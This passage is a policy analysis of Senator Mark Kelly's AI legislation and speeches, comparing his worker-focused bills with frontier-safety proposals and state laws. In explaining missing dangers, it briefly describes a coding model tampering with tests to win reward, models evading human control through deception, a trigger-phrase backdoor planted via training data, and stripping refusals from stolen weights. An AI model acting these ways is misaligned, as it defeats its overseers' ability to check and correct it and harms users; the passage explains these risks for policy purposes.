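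It does not settle how he would vote on a deal that many in Congress might find tempting: strong federal rules for AI companies in exchange for overriding state laws. A national minimum for chatbot warnings is also easier to support than 50 different testing regimes for the same AI model.

### The Make AI Work for Americans Act

Kelly introduced the bill to create the AI Horizon Fund on 24 September 2026, two days after previewing it in a floor speech. According to Roll Call, the largest technology companies would pay new taxes on digital advertising revenue, on AI usage, measured by the data it generates, and on the "excess profits" of AI firms. The fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation, which it would repay to the Treasury over time.

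The taxes differ from the options in the roadmap. The charge on power, water and land is gone, and the usage tax is new. It partly addresses the objection that few AI companies had profits to tax, because a company would owe it once people used its products heavily, even if it made no profit. The advertising tax now applies to revenue instead of profits, and revenue is harder to shrink with accounting.

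Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise each year. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, called the revenue proposals "admirably detailed" in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Dividing $30 billion among the 12 million job transitions mentioned in the roadmap gives $2,500 for each.

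The money would go to paid service jobs that lead to careers that rely on human judgment and relationships, to small businesses and entrepreneurs, and to unemployment benefits that would replace at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. Kelly also listed worker training in the floor speech, which is excerpted in Blog for Arizona's *Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a Secure and Regulated AI System* (2026).

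The roadmap suggested the fund could support safety testing, but testing is not among the programs Roll Call describes or the uses Kelly named in his speech. The bill's stated purpose includes "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". That phrase could be stretched to cover testing, but the programs under it are about jobs and income. The council overseeing the fund would consist of AI experts, including some from labor, higher education and workforce development, which also suggests a focus on jobs.

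Infrastructure also seems to be missing from the legislation. O'Sullivan (2026) wrote in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* that companies would contribute to power and water systems. That matches the roadmap's fund better than the programs described by Roll Call, which treats energy and the grid as part of Kelly's broader plan.

The supporters talk mostly about workers too. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers called innovation and safety "two sides of the same coin", then praised the bill for investing in skills and stability. Jon Shirley, the former Microsoft president, said AI companies should pay to fix the harms they cause to society. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, whose office could sue companies under Kelly's chatbot bill, spoke only about preparing the state's workers.

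Kelly had expected bipartisan support for a bill to create such a fund, according to MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation*, but it had no cosponsors from either party when he introduced it. A rival plan from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, which would give the government a 50 percent stake in large AI companies, also had none. Kelly has found Republican partners more easily for bills that impose no new tax. Jim Banks and Todd Young, both of Indiana, joined him on the AI DATA Act, which would improve federal data on how AI affects jobs, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*.

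## Does Kelly address the dangers of the most advanced AI systems?

The roadmap barely addresses the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Kelly has said more about them since then, but his bills have changed much less. On the Senate floor in September 2026, he quoted a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### How Kelly uses the word "frontier"

Safety researchers single out "frontier" models because new and dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. Senator Mark Kelly uses the word three times in "AI for America," each time about companies and money, not about what their models can do. He writes that frontier companies strain public infrastructure and should strengthen it, and that the biggest of them should pay into the AI Horizon Fund.

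He also leaves out the two dangers that people worried about frontier models discuss most. One is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. A possible cause is misaligned goals. Developers train a model by rewarding good results, but it may learn to pursue something they did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. The other danger is that a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon that they could not have made alone.

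Kelly's proposal to test new models for "potential misuse" could cover weapons. A tester would ask the model for help with a pathogen and see how much it helped. But misuse requires a person with bad intentions. A model with misaligned goals can do damage even when the user asks for something harmless, and a tester who only makes malicious requests could miss it.

The only other part of the roadmap that could cover these dangers is the last of the six questions in the trust chapter, about how governments should respond to "significant AI-related incidents or emerging threats". Losing control of an AI system would surely qualify, but so might a large data breach, and Kelly gives no examples.

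These dangers were already familiar in September 2025. Biden's 2023 executive order had singled out models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Kelly's paper also supports red-teaming, but it doesn't include the order's list of reasons for it.

### Protecting AI from thieves

Within six months of the roadmap's release, Kelly and Todd Young, the Indiana Republican, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, Kelly's first bill about advanced AI. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, to write security guidance for advanced AI. The aim is to stop foreign adversaries from stealing or sabotaging the technology, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Kelly's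 office. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House. The moderator at Brookings asked Kelly about the bill in March 2026.

Kelly's office says the bill grew out of the roadmap. The closest passages in the roadmap cover securing data centers and making components in America, partly to keep technology "out of the hands of adversaries like China".

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training, and can retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in. The developer cannot take the copy offline or monitor how people use it. So preventing theft does make the public safer.

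Preventing sabotage overlaps with safety even more. An intruder who could alter the training data might make a model write insecure code when a certain phrase appears in its prompt, but behave normally otherwise. Looking for that kind of hidden behavior is similar to looking for misaligned goals.

But a company could follow the NSA's advice perfectly and still release a dangerous model. If a model can walk a novice through making a pathogen, good security keeps a foreign spy from stealing the weights, but the novice can still buy a subscription. The company also can't learn from its security measures whether its model will stay within its instructions during a long, unsupervised task.

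The bill is also about guidance, and Kelly's office mentions no duty for AI companies to follow it and no penalty for ignoring it. At Brookings, Kelly said the purpose was to protect AI at defense companies and at agencies such as the CIA and the NSA itself. He did not list the companies that train the leading models, although their weights are probably what a foreign government would most want.

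### Weapons and the Anthropic dispute

Kelly gave the Brookings talk on 11 March 2026, during a fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut ties, Trump ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, MeriTalk reported.

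Kelly took Anthropic's side. He thought the two parties should have settled the limits before signing a contract, but he called it reasonable for any contractor to say there are things the military should not do. He also agreed with the company on weapons. He said "you should" have a human in the loop, or at least a human monitoring the system, when that is possible. Having a human in the loop means that a person approves a machine's decision before it takes effect.

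He then made an exception for speed, and said the military already makes such exceptions. As an example, he said that in the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft fired anti-radar missiles over his head before the Iraqis had switched on their radar. When a radar came on, the missile's electronics found it and steered toward it, without a person approving that particular target.

The example shows that the military accepts some automatic targeting. It is weaker evidence that AI can be trusted with targeting, because the missile looked for one kind of signal from one kind of equipment, and a person had decided when and where to fire it. A system that picks out people or vehicles on video can go wrong in many more ways. Zachary Burdette of RAND, a research organization, told the same audience that AI models' capability has outpaced their reliability and that some of their failures are unpredictable.

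Speed is also one of the main reasons to use AI in combat, so an exception for speed could cover most of the cases that worry people. A law would need a narrower exception. For example, it might let a ship's defenses fire automatically at incoming missiles but require a person to approve any attack on people.

The moderator, Elham Tabassi, pointed out that a private company's safety policy had been serving as a rule of engagement for the military. If Kelly is right that contractors may set such limits, the limits last only as long as the military keeps buying from that contractor, and a competitor with fewer scruples can take the contract. Tabassi asked whether Congress should act or leave this to the executive branch, and Kelly answered, "No, we should act on it."

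Kelly said he was working with colleagues on the "next NDAA", the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy each year. MeriTalk reported that he meant the act for fiscal year 2026, but Trump had already signed that one in December 2025, so Kelly presumably meant the act for fiscal year 2027.

The closest Kelly had come to discussing control of AI was the idea of keeping a human in the loop, which determines who may decide to use force. That is a different problem from what safety researchers call loss of control. A human in the loop works only if the machine waits for the person's decision and the person has enough time and information to refuse.

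At the end of the talk, Tabassi asked what the country most urgently needs to get right. Kelly put jobs first and electricity second, then said AI safety was "another big piece". He illustrated it with social media and children. The standards he called for at the Center for American Progress in late 2025 were about civil rights and privacy.

### The abandoned executive order

By late May 2026, Kelly was writing about the testing of frontier models. In a Substack piece, he responded to Trump's decision to abandon an executive order after powerful technology executives objected. Kelly understood from news reports that the order would have created a voluntary process for government agencies to check some frontier systems for risks and vulnerabilities before their public release.

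Kelly thought a voluntary process did not go "nearly far enough" and was angry that the industry had stopped even that. He wrote that American policy should not depend on "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last".

This is Kelly's clearest statement on the safety of frontier AI. His earlier roadmap called mandatory red-teaming "one approach", and here he rejected the voluntary alternative.

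He still did not say what would go far enough. In the excerpts his office published, Kelly calls for safeguards and for companies to deploy AI "safely and responsibly", but he doesn't name an agency, a test or a consequence for failing it. When he lists what AI will affect, he names work, the energy grid, cybersecurity and competition with China. Someone who shares his view could want anything from requiring companies to hand over test results to requiring a federal license for every large model.

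A voluntary process also has advantages. An agency could start it before Congress agreed on a law, and the agency's staff would learn which tests are useful. But the company with the most worrying model has the strongest reason not to take part.

### The September 2026 floor speech

The debate over AI safety had grown much more intense by the time Kelly spoke in the Senate on 22 September 2026. AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns and some of the field's leaders were asking for stronger government oversight, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Roll Call also mentioned reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked without anyone prompting them to.

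Kelly began by saying that flying the space shuttle is "not one dangerous moment", because the danger never stops and the crew has to study the data and listen to the alarms. He then accused the government of ignoring an alarm about AI. He said people inside the industry were discussing the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade" while the White House lobbied against regulation. According to Kelly, Trump had called Americans' fears a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress was not qualified to write guardrails.

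Kelly then called for action and announced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax technology companies to support workers.

This bill is the only specific remedy Kelly offers in the long excerpts that Blog for Arizona published. He clearly wants new guardrails, since he attacks Trump for seeing no need for them, but he does not describe any. More generous unemployment benefits would help a paralegal who loses her job to AI, but they would do nothing about a system that people cannot stop.

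Kelly treated the fear of losing jobs to AI and the fear of losing control of it almost as one. In a passage quoted by O'Sullivan, he said Arizonans wonder whether their children will have careers "or have a future at all". Many voters probably feel both fears, but the two call for different laws because a country could solve either problem without solving the other. Retraining every displaced worker, for example, would not keep an AI system under control.

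Kelly may not believe the prediction he quoted. He did not name its author or say in those excerpts whether he agreed. At Brookings he had said that anyone who claims to know what AI will do to jobs is probably lying, and he may be just as unsure about extinction. If so, he used the quotation mainly to embarrass the White House. Even so, a senator who cannot rule out extinction has a good reason to require testing, and Kelly had argued in May that testing is needed when the stakes are high.

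### What other lawmakers have proposed

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, where Kelly also sits, presented his own legislative agenda for AI on 21 July 2026. Much of it covers the same ground as Kelly's roadmap, including infrastructure and workers. *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists "promoting competition and safety" as one of the agenda's four priorities, whereas Kelly's chapter on safety has no numbered recommendations. Warner also argues that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China, a view Kelly shares.

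Bernie Sanders went much further the day after Kelly's speech. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything. A ban would address the warning Kelly quoted much more directly than a workers' fund would. But it would be hard to apply, since Congress would have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, and an American ban would not bind China. The agency could be useful even if the ban proved unworkable, because someone in government would be responsible for knowing what the newest models can do.

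Two states have taken a more modest approach. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed twelve days after Kelly published the roadmap, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes dangers close to those missing from Kelly's paper: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

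New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires companies to get government approval before releasing a model. A company can comply with both laws by describing its precautions honestly and following them, even if the precautions are weak.

Kelly could propose a national version of these laws without settling the harder question of who may block a release. If the national law set a minimum and let states go further, it would treat state laws the same way his chatbot bill does.

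### Do his remedies lag behind his warnings?

Kelly has rejected voluntary testing as too weak and has repeated a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Yet a company could comply with his bills on security, chatbots and workers and still release a frontier model that no outsider had tested.

His defenders could reply that a senator should work on what can pass. Congress has dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and few have got far. Six days before Kelly's speech, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked an AI "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Both men are Republicans, so even a member of the majority could not get a bill about shutting down AI past his own party. Kelly himself said at Brookings that if NASA had the Senate's rules,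 "the rocket ship would never leave the launchpad".

Senators also divide up the work, so few people expect one senator to write a bill on every danger he mentions. Warner has more seniority on intelligence matters, and Kelly has focused more on workers, electricity and older people.

This defense works well for the NSA bill, which has a Republican partner, requires little of companies and helps with part of the problem. It works badly for the bill Kelly announced in the floor speech, because a Republican Senate was unlikely to pass its three new taxes on technology companies and he introduced it without a cosponsor. Kelly had told the Brookings audience that he does not write "messaging" bills, which members introduce without intending them to become law. Perhaps he expects to find support later. But he proposed the taxes despite their poor prospects, so poor prospects do not explain why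 he didn't also propose a rule on frontier testing.

Kelly's priorities explain it better. He has repeatedly said his AI policy should focus on workers, and he seems to mean it. Politics may matter too, since Roll Call describes him as a much-discussed presidential hopeful for 2028 in a party that has not settled on a plan for AI safety. Job losses are easier to explain to voters than misaligned goals, and unions already support his fund.

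Leaving frontier bills to colleagues would also be easier to defend if Kelly said which of those bills he supports. He took a position on children's safety without writing a bill himself, by signing on to Hawley's GUARD Act.
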